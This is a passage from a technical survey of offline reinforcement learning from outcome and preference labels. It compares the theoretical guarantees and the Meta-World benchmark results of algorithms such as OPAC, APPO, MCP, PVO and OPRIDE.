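Jia and colleagues, and Ren and Xie, differ from Zhan and colleagues in assuming that a single Markov policy generated all the trajectories. Such a policy chooses each action using only the current step and state, so given the state, the action is independent of earlier actions. No Markov policy could have produced the pooled log or the data in the first lower bound of Zhan and colleagues, because in both, the second action depends on the first even though the state is the same.

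Let $f_h(s,a)$ be the error of an estimated reward at step $h$, and let $f(\tau)$ be the sum of the errors along a trajectory. Trajectory labels keep $f(\tau)$ small on the data, but the learner needs it to be small on average under another policy $\pi$. Jia and colleagues prove a change-of-measure lemma for errors between $-1$ and $1$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi|f(\tau)|\ \lesssim\ \sqrt{H^3\,C_{\rm step}(\pi)\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[f(\tau)^2]} .$$

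Their argument conditions on one state in the middle of a trajectory. Given that state, what happened before is independent of what happens after, so the variances of the summed errors before and after it add up. If the total error hardly varies, neither partial sum can vary much, and a later error cannot cancel a large early one. States where this fails must be rare in the data, and per-step coverage then makes them rare under $\pi$ as well.

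Ren and Xie use a sharper inequality for the average error, based on a lemma that they credit to Yuan and colleagues (2025):

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[f(\tau)]-\mathbb{E}_\mu[f(\tau)]\big)^2\ \le\ H\,C_{\rm step}(\pi)\,\operatorname{Var}_\mu\big(f(\tau)\big).$$

A short proof of this shows where the Markov assumption enters. If we treat the errors $f_h$ as rewards, the data policy has value functions $Q_h^\mu$ and $V_h^\mu$ and advantage function $A_h=Q_h^\mu-V_h^\mu$.

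1. Unrolling the Bellman equation along $\pi$ gives $\mathbb{E}_\pi[f]-\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]=\sum_h\mathbb{E}_\pi[A_h(s_h,a_h)]$.
2. Per-step coverage gives $(\mathbb{E}_\pi[A_h])^2\le\mathbb{E}_\pi[A_h^2]\le C_{\rm step}(\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[A_h^2]$.
3. On the data, $f(\tau)$ minus its mean is a sum of surprises, one for each action and one for each transition. Surprises at different times are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. The action surprises are the $A_h$, and hence $\sum_h\mathbb{E}_\mu[A_h^2]\le\operatorname{Var}_\mu(f)$.

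The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality combines the three steps and contributes the factor $H$.

All of this requires $A_h$ to be a function of the current state and action. In the pooled log, a high dose at visit 1 guarantees a high dose at visit 2. The advantage of the first dose therefore includes the error at both visits, and the second dose is fully predictable. The variance reflects only the sum of the two errors, but a policy that mixes the doses separates the two errors.

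Estimating $\delta_1$ does not require the doses to be strictly independent. Suppose the second dose copies the first nine times out of ten and is otherwise a fresh coin flip. If the preferences are weak, so that the logistic slope is nearly constant, estimating $\delta_1$ takes about five times as many comparisons as with independent doses. The number of comparisons needed grows without limit only as the copying becomes perfect.

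Adding the doctor's name or the previous dose to the state would make each doctor's behaviour Markov, but no record would show a low dose following a high one, so $C_{\rm step}$ would be infinite for the policy high-then-low. Jia and colleagues note the same effect in language models, where the state is all the text so far. The last state then contains nearly the whole trajectory, so per-step coverage is essentially per-trajectory coverage.

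PEVI needs no Markov assumption. With per-step rewards, it can combine one doctor's good first decision with another's good second decision. When labels cover whole trajectories, the learner can do this only if the log contains enough variation for it to infer which decision was responsible for the result.

### From trajectory totals to a policy

Jia and colleagues use their lemma to convert data with trajectory totals into ordinary offline data. The learner splits the trajectories in half and uses the first half to fit a per-step reward function from a class $\mathcal R$. The fit uses least squares to match the function's sums over each trajectory to the totals. The learner then labels every step of the second half with the fitted rewards and runs any offline algorithm on the result.

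For returns between 0 and 1, the fitted rewards misjudge the value of a policy $\pi$ by at most order

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\rm step}(\pi)\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}} .$$

Because the offline algorithm could return any policy, the final guarantee requires coverage of every policy in the class. Jia and colleagues remove this requirement with pessimism, fitting a separate reward function for each policy. For returns between 0 and $H$, the error is $H$ times as large, which makes it of order $H^{5/2}$. The sharper inequality would reduce this to $H^{3/2}$.

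The algorithm of Ren and Xie, OPAC (outcome-based pessimistic actor-critic), fits the rewards and values together. For the current policy $\pi$, it searches for the value function $f$ and reward function $r$ that minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{h=1}^H\big[f_h(s_h^i,\pi)-f_h(s_h^i,a_h^i)\big]+\beta\,L_{\rm Bellman}(\pi,r,f)+\beta\,L_{\rm return}(r).$$

The first term estimates how much better $\pi$ is than the data policy. $L_{\rm Bellman}$ is the loss from Bellman-consistent pessimism, with the candidate $r$ in place of observed rewards, and $L_{\rm return}$ is the mean squared error in predicting the trajectory labels. OPAC therefore evaluates $\pi$ under the least favourable $f$ and $r$ that still fit the data reasonably well, without computing an elliptical norm. It then raises the probability of actions with high $f$, as the actor-critic method of 2021 does. After $K$ rounds, it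 returns a random mixture of the policies.

The theorem requires that $\mathcal R$ contain the true rewards, and that the class of value functions contain reward plus expected next value for every candidate reward and policy. With exact classes and $K\ge n$,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\tilde O\left(H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{\rm step}(\pi^*)}{n}}\right),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides logarithms, including those of the sizes of the classes. Only the optimal policy needs coverage. To reach suboptimality $\varepsilon$ with constant coverage, the learner needs of order $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories.

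A linear MDP satisfies the conditions with linear value functions. The logarithm of the class size is then of order $dH$, so the explicit bound is of order $\sqrt d\,H^{5/2}\sqrt{C_{\rm step}/n}$. This grows more slowly with $d$ than PEVI's $d^{3/2}H^2/\sqrt n$, but PEVI needs coverage only of feature directions, while $C_{\rm step}$ requires the data to include every state and action that the optimal policy reaches.

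### The price of one label

Ren and Xie also prove that no algorithm can do better than order $H^2/\sqrt n$ in the worst case. Their hard problem is a chain with one state per step and two actions. At each step, one action gives a reward of $(1+\Delta)/2$ and the other gives $(1-\Delta)/2$. The data policy chooses each action with probability $1/2$, so $C_{\rm step}\le2$. A trajectory with return $R$ is labeled $H$ with probability $R/H$ and 0 otherwise. The label's mean is therefore $R$, but its standard deviation is about $H/2$.

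After $n$ such labels, the learner can estimate the effect of a single action only to within about $H/\sqrt n$. If $\Delta$ is somewhat smaller than this error, the learner chooses the wrong action at a constant fraction of the $H$ steps and loses about $\Delta$ each time, so its total loss is of order $H^2/\sqrt n$.

For comparison, Ren and Xie cite a lower bound of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ for data with a reward at every step, from *Policy Finetuning* (2021) by Xie, Jiang and colleagues. They attribute the extra factor of $H$ to compressing $H$ rewards into one label. How much information the compression loses depends on the noise in the label, however. The same chain shows this if each action's reward is 0 or 1 with the means above:

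| What the learner sees | Standard deviation of the noise | Trajectories needed, up to constants | With $H=20$, $\varepsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each 0-or-1 reward | 1/2 per step | $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ | 400 |
| The sum of these rewards | $\sqrt H/2$ | $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ | 8,000 |
| One label, 0 or $H$ | $H/2$ | $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ | 160,000 |
| The exact sum of the mean rewards | 0 | about $H$ | 20 |

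On this chain, observing only the sum of the rewards increases the data required by a factor of $H$, and replacing the sum with an all-or-nothing label increases it by another factor of $H$. If the label were the sum of the noisy rewards, the chain would require no more data than the per-step lower bound of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, which comes from a different family of problems. The rate $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ is therefore fair for records that show only whether a patient recovered, but too pessimistic for a log of final scores with little noise.

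The two bounds of Ren and Xie also match less closely than their notation suggests. The chain has $2^H$ possible reward functions, so $\log|\mathcal R|$ is of order $H$. The upper bound's term for fitting rewards is of order $H^{3/2}\sqrt{\log|\mathcal R|/n}$, which is $H^2/\sqrt n$ here. But its term for fitting value functions is of order $H^{5/2}/\sqrt n$ once the logarithms are written out, so on this family the guarantee for OPAC is larger than the lower bound by a factor of at least $\sqrt H$.

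### Comparisons and the range of returns

For comparison data, OPAC replaces the squared error in the totals with the logistic loss on the labels. The variance inequality suits this case because adding a constant to every return changes neither side. Ren and Xie say the resulting guarantee keeps the rate $H^2\sqrt{C_{\rm step}/n}$ up to constants of the preference model, which they treat as fixed, but these constants depend on $H$.

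Their judge prefers $\tau$ to $\tau'$ with probability $\sigma(\gamma[R(\tau)-R(\tau')])$, where a larger $\gamma$ means a more reliable judge. The guarantee multiplies the rate by $\sqrt{1+1/\alpha}$, where

$$\frac1\alpha=\frac{2}{\gamma^2}\big(2+e^{\gamma H}+e^{-\gamma H}\big).$$

For $\gamma=1$ this is $2\kappa$, twice the link constant for return differences up to $H$. A second constant in the theorem grows only linearly with $H$, and its term is smaller. The multiplier is about 210 for $H=10$ and 31,000 for $H=20$, so the guarantee still grows exponentially with the horizon.

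It grows more slowly than the earlier guarantees, though. With returns between 0 and 10, the exponential factors are:

| Guarantee | Factor in the suboptimality | Value | Factor in the number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | $e^{2H}$ | 490 million | $2\times10^{17}$ |
| Zhan and colleagues | $\kappa$ | 22,000 | 490 million |
| Ren and Xie | $\sqrt{1+2\kappa}$ | 210 | 44,000 |

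Ren and Xie bound the expected logistic loss directly, which avoids FREEHAND's conversion from preference probabilities to returns and the factor of $\kappa$ it introduces. The curvature of this loss is at least $1/\kappa$, so the squared error in the return difference is at most $2\kappa$ times the excess loss, and the error itself grows like $\sqrt\kappa$. This approach uses the fact that labels for very unequal pairs, though uninformative, have little noise.

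A small change to OPAC would improve the guarantee further. Ren and Xie give the Bellman loss and the preference loss the same weight $\beta$, so the exponential factor also multiplies the error from learning the values. With two separate weights, the same proof gives a bound of order

$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{\rm step}}{n}}+H\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,C_{\rm step}}{n}}$$

for $\gamma=1$, up to logarithms. As in FREEHAND, the link constant then affects only the reward term.

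The formula for $\alpha$ also shows that a more reliable judge can make the guarantee worse. The multiplier is smallest when the judge's reliability $\gamma$ is about $2.4/H$, where it is about $2.1H$, or 43 for $H=20$. It is larger for a less reliable judge, whose labels are close to coin flips, and for a more reliable one, whose labels are nearly certain for most possible return differences. The guarantee is therefore polynomial in $H$ if $\gamma$ shrinks in proportion to $1/H$, but not if $\gamma$ stays fixed.

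Jia and colleagues call the exponential dependence fundamental to the Bradley-Terry-Luce model and note that it appears throughout the theoretical literature. For some datasets it is unavoidable. Suppose three trajectories have returns of 10, 9 and 0, and the data compare each of the first two only with the third. The worst trajectory wins about once in 22,000 comparisons against the best and once in 8,100 against the second best. The learner can tell the two good trajectories apart only by counting these rare wins, so it needs tens of thousands of comparisons. That number is of order $\kappa$, in line with the $\sqrt\kappa$ in Ren and Xie's guarantee.

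However, Ren and Xie's theorem assumes that both trajectories in a pair are independent draws from the same policy. If both good trajectories are common, such data will also compare them with each other, and those comparisons are informative. Random behaviour over many steps also rarely produces extreme differences in total reward. If a policy flips a coin at each of 20 steps to choose between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 0, the average slope of the logistic curve over its pairs is about 0.11. The smallest possible slope, which the proof uses for every pair, is about two billionths. The example with three trajectories therefore does not settle whether the exponential factor is necessary under their assumptions.

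Jia and colleagues also apply their analysis to direct preference optimisation, which fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. Their bound contains only $C_{\rm step}$ and the factor $e^{2H}$, but it assumes deterministic transitions and a limit on how much any policy in the class can change the probability of a whole trajectory. With deterministic transitions, that limit also bounds $C_{\rm traj}$.

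Changing the feedback or the choice of pairs can reduce the exponential factor. In the offline setting, comparing single actions instead of whole trajectories does this. An online learner can also try to pair trajectories with similar returns, where labels are most informative, but the 2026 regret bound of Pavlovic and colleagues shows that online learning does not automatically remove the factor.

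### When every step must succeed

The positive results also depend on the return being a sum of per-step rewards. Mathematical proofs don't fit this, because one invalid step can make the whole argument worthless. Ren and Xie model such tasks with a reward of 0 or 1 at each step and an outcome equal to the product of these rewards, so a trajectory succeeds only if every step does. The goal is to maximise the probability of success.

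Their lower bound uses a chain with two actions per step, where only one secret sequence of $H$ actions succeeds. The data policy flips a coin at each step. It is Markov, and $C_{\rm step}=2$ for the optimal policy, but a random trajectory succeeds with probability $2^{-H}$ and every failure produces the same label. They prove that the worst-case expected suboptimality of any algorithm is at least

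$$\frac14\big(1-n\,2^{1-H}\big).$$

Getting below 1/8 therefore takes more than $2^{H-2}$ trajectories, or about 262,000 for $H=20$. Even with that many, the log has only about a 22 per cent chance of containing a success. If the log marked each step as right or wrong, one trajectory would reveal the whole sequence. If it gave only the number of correct steps in each trajectory, about 20 trajectories would be enough.

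Ren and Xie extend OPAC to outcomes that combine rewards in ways other than summing them, with a guarantee that depends on how well the outcomes distinguish different reward functions. They measure this with the ratio of the squared difference between two reward functions, summed over steps, to the mean squared difference between their outcomes. In the secret-sequence problem, the ratio can reach $H2^{H-1}$, which makes the guarantee useless. But a large ratio does not prove that a problem is hard. For ordinary sums, the ratio is infinite if the learner can move a constant from one step's rewards to another's, but the original OPAC theorem covers that case.

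The exponential data requirement also depends on the data policy. If each logged action were correct with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, about one trajectory in eight would succeed at $H=20$, and a single success would reveal the correct action sequence.

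## 2023 to 2026: algorithms that can be run

Later algorithms change FREEHAND in different ways, and each change gives up part of its original guarantee. Ren and Xie's OPAC replaces FREEHAND's explicit confidence sets with a loss function. Several other groups have turned its intractable max-min problem into procedures that can be run with gradient descent. Others have dropped the worst-case objective and instead keep the policy close to the logged actions.

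### Turning the constraint into a loss

For each policy, FREEHAND searches for the least favourable reward function whose likelihood is close to the maximum. The usual way to remove such a constraint is to add it to the objective with a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier. Let $L(r)$ be the average negative log-likelihood of the labels and $J(\mu;r)$ the mean return of the logged trajectories under the reward $r$. The search becomes

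$$\min_r\ \Big\{J(\pi;r)-J(\mu;r)+\beta L(r)\Big\}.$$

In convex problems, some value of $\beta$ gives the same solution as the constraint, but that value depends on the policy, and a practical algorithm uses one fixed $\beta$ for all policies.

Linear rewards show what this does to the penalty. Let $x=\bar\phi^\pi-v$, where $v$ is the mean summed feature vector of the log, and approximate $L$ near its minimum by $\tfrac12\|w-\hat\theta\|_M^2$. Then

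$$\min_w\Big\{w^\top x+\frac\beta2\|w-\hat\theta\|_M^2\Big\}=\hat\theta^\top x-\frac{1}{2\beta}\|x\|_{M^{-1}}^2 .$$

In the Lagrangian form, the learner now subtracts a multiple of the square of the elliptical norm. In the earlier example for pessimistic MLE, two policies had norms of 2.1 and 6.3, and with $\epsilon=0.2$ their penalties were 0.42 and 1.26. With $\beta=10.5$, the Lagrangian penalties are 0.21 and 1.90, which is smaller for the well-covered policy and larger for the other.

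If the ellipsoid of radius $\epsilon$ contains the true parameter, the suboptimality relative to $\pi$ is at most

$$\epsilon\|x\|_{M^{-1}}+\frac{1}{2\beta}\|x\|_{M^{-1}}^2+\frac{\beta\epsilon^2}{2}.$$

At $\beta=\|x\|_{M^{-1}}/\epsilon$ this equals $2\epsilon\|x\|_{M^{-1}}$, the guarantee of pessimistic MLE. Since $\epsilon$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, the multiplier $\beta$ has to grow like $\sqrt n$. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, the penalty would stay the same regardless of the number of comparisons. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* similarly warns that the likelihood term without its multiplier does not guarantee statistical efficiency.

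### Training the reward against the policy

APPO, the algorithm in that paper, replaces the likelihood term with the average absolute disagreement between a candidate $r$ and the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat r$ over pairs of logged trajectories:

$$\mathcal E(r)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau,\tau'\sim\mu}\Big|\big[r(\tau)-r(\tau')\big]-\big[\hat r(\tau)-\hat r(\tau')\big]\Big| .$$

An adversary chooses $r$ to minimise $J(\pi;r)-J(\mu;r)+\lambda\,\mathcal E(r)$, the policy moves towards actions that do well under this $r$, and the two steps alternate. Computing $\mathcal E$ requires no labels, so unlabelled trajectories help.

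The absolute value makes the adversary's response all-or-nothing. Suppose that, in a one-step problem, a share $p$ of the data takes a certain action, and a policy always takes it. Lowering that action's reward by $\delta$ reduces the policy's advantage by $(1-p)\delta$. Two logged records differ in whether they contain the action with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the adversary incurs a penalty of $2p(1-p)\lambda\delta$. It therefore leaves the reward unchanged if $p>1/(2\lambda)$ and otherwise lowers it as far as the class of candidates allows. With $\lambda=5$ the threshold is a share of 10 per cent however many records the log contains, whereas an elliptical penalty would shrink as records accumulated.

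The theorem uses the same mechanism and requires $\lambda$ to exceed the trajectory coverage coefficient $C_{\rm traj}(\pi^*)$. The adversary then gains nothing by departing from $\hat r$ when it evaluates $\pi^*$, although it can still lower the value of policies with worse coverage. Because $C_{\rm traj}(\pi^*)$ is unknown in practice, $\lambda$ must be tuned.

If the transitions are unknown, the learner can't compute $J(\pi;r)$ directly. APPO gets round this by searching over Q-functions $f$ instead of rewards. Any $f$ is the Q-function of $\pi$ for the reward that the Bellman equation implies,

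$$r_{f,h}(s,a)=f_h(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[f_{h+1}(s',\pi)\big],$$

and the advantage of $\pi$ over the data under this reward is $\sum_h\mathbb{E}_\mu[f_h(s_h,\pi)-f_h(s_h,a_h)]$. The log contains everything needed to estimate this sum, which is also the first term of OPAC's objective.

For returns between 0 and $H$, APPO reaches suboptimality $\varepsilon$ with on the order of $C_{\rm traj}^2\kappa^2H/\varepsilon^2$ labelled pairs, times the logarithm of the size of the reward class. FREEHAND's requirement has the same dependence on $\varepsilon$ and $\kappa$ but grows linearly in $C_{\rm traj}$, not quadratically, although the APPO paper describes the two as matching. APPO also needs on the order of $H^9/\varepsilon^4$ unlabelled trajectories, up to logarithms, while FREEHAND needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many unlabelled trajectories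 for APPO and four times as many for FREEHAND. APPO's requirement is larger because its proof has to cover every policy that the training rounds could produce, and reaching a smaller error takes more rounds.

### Planning in a learned simulator

Another approach is to fit a transition model to the log and use it as a simulator. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, generate trajectories in such a model and ask a judge to compare them. Their method, Sim-OPRL, is optimistic about rewards when it chooses what to ask and pessimistic where the log says little about transitions. It measures uncertainty by the width of a confidence set. For the reward of a trajectory this is

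$$u_R(\tau)=\sup_{r_1,r_2\in\mathcal R}|r_1(\tau)-r_2(\tau)| .$$

When rewards are linear and $\mathcal R$ is the ellipsoid of pessimistic MLE, the width is exactly $2\epsilon\|\phi(\tau)\|_{M^{-1}}$. For neural networks the supremum is intractable, so a common substitute is to train several networks and measure how much their predictions differ. Sim-OPRL chooses which trajectories to compare, so its guarantee does not depend on how well existing labels cover the optimal policy. However, it requires a judge who is still available and can assess simulated trajectories.

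Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, work with a fixed set of labels. Their algorithm, MCP (model-based conservative planning), trains an adversarial reward $r$ and an adversarial transition model $P$ together:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{r,P}\ \Big\{J(\pi;r,P)-J(\mu;r)+\lambda_1\mathcal E_1(r)+\lambda_2\mathcal E_2(P)\Big\}.$$

The term $\mathcal E_1$ is APPO's disagreement computed on the labelled pairs, and $\mathcal E_2$ compares $P$ with the maximum likelihood model at the logged transitions. The theorem assumes that both classes contain the truth and that returns are bounded. For returns up to $H$ and enough training rounds, the suboptimality relative to a policy $\pi$ is of order

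$$\kappa H\,C_R(\pi)\sqrt{\frac{\log N_R}{n}}+H^2\big(C_P(\pi)+M_P\big)\sqrt{\frac{\log N_P}{n}},$$

where $C_R$ and $C_P$ are coverage coefficients similar to FREEHAND's and $N_R$ and $N_P$ measure the sizes of the classes. This restores the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate.

$M_P$ is a coverage coefficient for every policy that the algorithm visits during training, although Wang and Zhou present the result as requiring coverage only of the comparison policy. Training starts from the uniform policy, which takes every action, including any missing from the log. If a candidate model can fit the log perfectly and still be wrong about such an action, $M_P$ can be infinite. Pessimism is supposed to remove this dependence on the learner's own policies, as it does in PEVI.

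The transition term's second weakness is that it compares the two models' probabilities only at the next state that occurred. If 1,000 next states are equally likely, a model that gives all of them probability zero differs from the truth by only 0.001 at each observed state. Yet the proofs for two special cases treat a small $\mathcal E_2$ as if it made the full distributions close. Comparing full distributions would avoid the problem. In one of those special cases, the next state is a linear function of known features plus normal noise, and the model's error is bounded by the elliptical norm of the features, which MCP never computes.

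### Linear programs and text generation

With known transitions and finitely many states, the max-min problem can be a linear program. In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations and Feedback* (2024), Kim, Zhang and colleagues estimate a set of rewards defined by linear inequalities, without assuming the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. Each comparison adds the requirement that the preferred trajectory have the higher return.

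Write such a set as $\{r:Ar\ge b\}$, and let $q$ and $q_{\rm ref}$ be the occupancy measures of the policy and the reference. By linear programming duality,

$$\min_{Ar\ge b}\ r^\top(q-q_{\rm ref})=\max_{y\ge0}\ \big\{b^\top y:\ A^\top y=q-q_{\rm ref}\big\}.$$

The learner can therefore maximise over $q$ and $y$ in a single linear program, whereas the concave form of pessimistic MLE needs a cone program. But a noisy judge, who sometimes prefers the worse trajectory, will produce contradictory inequalities, so the learner has to allow some slack.

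Text generation has far too many states for such a program, but its transitions are known, because choosing a token appends it to the text. The learner therefore needs a confidence set only for the reward. If it treats the whole response as one action, as Zhu and colleagues do, it also needs no backward recursion.

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, combine the elliptical penalty with the objective that developers of language models use. This objective subtracts $\eta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from a starting model $\pi_0$. For linear rewards and a penalty on each response, the best policy has a closed form:

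$$\hat\pi(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_0(a\mid s)\exp\Big(\frac1\eta\big[\hat\theta^\top\phi(s,a)-\epsilon\|\phi(s,a)-v\|_{M^{-1}}\big]\Big).$$

The three-part argument for pessimistic MLE still applies, and bounds the loss in the regularised objective by $2\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\|\phi(s,a)-v\|_{M^{-1}}$ for every comparison policy $\pi$.

The KL term alone is a weak substitute for the penalty because it ignores how much data supports an estimate. Suppose a response has probability 0.001 under $\pi_0$, the learner overestimates its reward by 1, and all responses are actually equally good. With $\eta=0.1$, the policy gives that response a probability of 0.96. Subtracting a penalty of 1 from its estimated reward would bring the probability back to 0.001. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* attributes a bound with the same weakness to Chang and colleagues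 (2024), who combine a maximum likelihood reward with a KL limit and some online interaction. Their bound requires good coverage of every policy within the limit, as well as the optimal one.

### Keeping to the logged actions

Much applied work uses neither confidence sets nor adversaries. *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (Xu, Suresh and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that first learns a reward and then restricts the policy to actions that the data support. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) addresses the risk that a policy will join pieces of different trajectories because the learned reward overrates some of the pieces. Its method balances value learning against imitation of logged trajectories with high returns.

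A rule that admits every logged action takes no account of how often each was tried. In the bandit with 910 records of the best action and one record of each of 90 others, it would admit all 91 actions, and those whose single reward happened to be high would still look best.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which most experiments use as a base, applies a softer version. It estimates the value of a state from the better logged actions there, then imitates logged actions, weighting each by $e^{\beta(Q-V)}$. With $\beta=10$, raising an action's estimated advantage by 0.1 multiplies its weight by 2.7. The algorithm never evaluates actions that aren't in the log.

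Kang and Oh (2026), in *Offline Preference-based Value Optimization*, who had also developed APPO, build on IQL. Their algorithm, PVO, has no adversary. It estimates a reward $\hat r$ and then looks for a Q-function $f$ whose implied reward agrees with it on differences between logged trajectories:

$$\min_f\ \sum_i\Big(\big[r_f(\tau_i)-r_f(\tau_i')\big]-\big[\hat r(\tau_i)-\hat r(\tau_i')\big]\Big)^2,\qquad r_{f,h}(s,a)=f_h(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'}f_{h+1}(s',a')\big].$$

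Ordinary Q-learning fits the estimated reward at every step, although comparisons determine only differences between total rewards. PVO's loss constrains only those differences.

The policy $\hat\pi$ that is greedy for $f$ is optimal for the reward $r_f$, so its true suboptimality is at most the error of $r_f$ along $\pi^*$ plus the error along $\hat\pi$, both measured relative to the data. To bound the second error, the theorem has to assume that the data cover every greedy policy, as with plain regression on per-step rewards. Under this assumption, the numbers of labelled and unlabelled trajectories needed are both of order $1/\varepsilon^2$.

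| Algorithm | Protection against overestimates | Coverage in the theorem | Data for suboptimality $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREEHAND | explicit confidence sets | comparison policy | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| APPO | adversarial Q-function | optimal policy | $1/\varepsilon^2$ labelled, $1/\varepsilon^4$ unlabelled |
| MCP | adversarial reward and transition model | comparison policy and all policies visited in training | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
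| PVO | none in the theorem; IQL's use of logged actions in practice | all greedy policies | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |

The implemented algorithms differ from the versions in the theorems. APPO and PVO replace the expected value of the next state with the value of the next state that occurred. In a random environment, this would favour value functions that vary little, because the squared or absolute error also includes noise from random transitions. The main benchmark uses simulated robots with deterministic physics, and Kang and Oh found no consistent difference there when they added a transition model. MCP's implementation adds a term for imitating logged actions, and it simulates only about two steps ahead.

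### Results with 500 and 1,000 comparisons

The main benchmark is Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. The "medium-replay" data come from the training runs of agents that succeeded about half the time. Each comparison is between two 25-step segments. A program produces the labels from the true reward, although Wang and Zhou's introduction mentions real human feedback. It records a tie when the segments' returns differ by 12.5 or less. The labels therefore have no noise and do not follow the Bradley-Terry-Luce model that most of the theory assumes.

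The table gives average success rates over eight tasks. Preference Transformer learns a reward from the whole segment, inverse preference learning (IPL) learns a Q-function directly from comparisons, and DPPO learns a policy directly.

| Method | 500 comparisons | 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| PVO | 66% | 69% |
| IQL with a learned reward | 54% | 59% |
| APPO | 54% | 56% |
| MCP | 49% | 54% |
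| Preference Transformer | 41% | 39% |
| IPL | 24% | 30% |
| DPPO | 15% | 16% |

With the true rewards, IQL succeeds 86 per cent of the time. The comparison between MCP and PVO is rough because the MCP figures come from a separate paper and are averages over three training runs. Wang and Zhou state that MCP has the best mean performance among the methods they compared. It has the best average rank, 2.25 against 2.81 for APPO, but APPO has the higher mean success rate. Average rank does not reflect how far a method falls behind on a given task. On the sweeping task with 500 comparisons, MCP succeeded 11 per cent of the time and Wang and Zhou's IQL baseline 87 per cent.

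MCP did better on two simulated bodies with many more joints, a humanoid and an ant. Its average return on the humanoid was 1,731, compared with 1,586 for IQL and 1,365 for APPO. On the ant, MCP earned 2,214, IQL 1,941 and APPO 1,638. All three methods also need little compute, with 100,000 training steps on one graphics card taking 23 minutes for IQL, 34 for MCP and 37 for APPO.

### Results with ten comparisons

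Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, ask how far a learner can get with very few labels if it may choose which logged segments to compare. Their algorithm trains two reward models and a value function for each, $V_1$ and $V_2$. It then requests a label for the pair that maximises

$$\Big|\big[V_1(\tau)-V_2(\tau)\big]-\big[V_1(\tau')-V_2(\tau')\big]\Big| .$$

The two models' predictions differ most on which of these segments is better and by how much. Disagreement between networks replaces the elliptical norm of a trajectory feature difference.

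OPRIDE also has a form of pessimism. It counts the next state's value at 70 per cent, instead of the usual 99 per cent, at the 30 per cent of steps where its value estimates disagree most. This lowers the estimate as long as future values are positive. Yang and colleagues prove a bound, but for an idealised algorithm that uses confidence sets. The bound's preference term is of order $\sqrt{\kappa/n}$ for $n$ comparisons.

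With ten comparisons per task, OPRIDE averaged 61 over 24 Meta-World tasks, on a scale where 100 is roughly an expert's return. A method that chooses comparisons by how much they reveal about the reward averaged 53, and Preference Transformer averaged 36. On six maze tasks, the three methods averaged 57, 53 and 50. More comparisons helped in some tasks. OPRIDE's score for hammering rose from 50 with ten comparisons to 76 with twenty, then levelled off near 80. Yang and colleagues also recruited 15 people to compare clips of five Atari games. OPRIDE scored highest in every game, including Breakout, where it scored 257 and the next best method scored 154.

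### Whether explicit pessimism helps

The most direct test in these papers compares Preference Transformer with and without a penalty on uncertain rewards, using the method of Hu and colleagues (2023). Across the 24 Meta-World tasks, the penalty lowered the average score from 36 to 33. The drop comes from one pushing task, where the score fell from 75 to 3. Without that task, the penalty raised the average by about one point. On the mazes, the penalty raised the average from 50 to 52. With human labels on Atari, it lowered the score in four of the five games.

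On seven Meta-World tasks with randomly chosen comparisons, Yang and colleagues' reduced discount raised the average score from 46 to 58, while the reward penalty raised it only to 47. A separate table in their paper changes both the way comparisons are chosen and whether the algorithm uses a reduced discount or a reward penalty. It appears to show that OPRIDE does much worse with the penalty, but the scores in the penalty column are identical to those for the penalty with random comparisons.

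The problem with Wang and Zhou's ablation is instead their interpretation of it. When they set $\lambda_1$ or $\lambda_2$ to zero on one task, the algorithm made little progress, and they concluded that these terms prevent over-optimism. But the terms tie the adversary to the data, and without them it can choose almost any reward or transition model, which makes the algorithm more pessimistic.

Increasing these weights weakens the pessimism by holding the adversary close to the maximum likelihood models. In their sensitivity test, raising $\lambda_1$ from 1 to 10 reduced success at opening a drawer from 99 to 86 per cent, and raising $\lambda_2$ from 0.03 to 1 reduced it from 99 to 80. On a second task, the largest weights lowered success by 14 and 8 percentage points relative to the best setting. These results suggest that some pessimism helps, although they rest on three runs per setting,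 and very large weights may also make training harder.

When whole algorithms are compared, APPO beats IQL in some experiments and loses in others. APPO succeeded 63 to 64 per cent of the time at pressing a button behind a wall, against 14 to 22 per cent for IQL with a learned reward and 56 per cent for IQL with the true reward. On "medium-expert" data, which mix expert, random and unrelated behaviour, Kang and Oh report averages of 71 per cent for PVO, 63 for IQL and 24 for APPO. They tuned IQL's imitation weight but kept APPO's published settings. In the earlier APPO paper, APPO had beaten IQL on two tasks with the same type of data, so the ranking depends on details of the dataset and the tuning.

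When Kang and Oh put PVO's loss into two other offline algorithms, both improved substantially. Their experiments isolate the benefit of matching trajectory differences. They do not show that a learner can do without pessimism, because PVO inherits IQL's reliance on logged actions.

None of the benchmark programs computes an elliptical norm. Zhu and colleagues tested a penalty based on that norm against plain maximum likelihood, but in a simulated problem with four actions.

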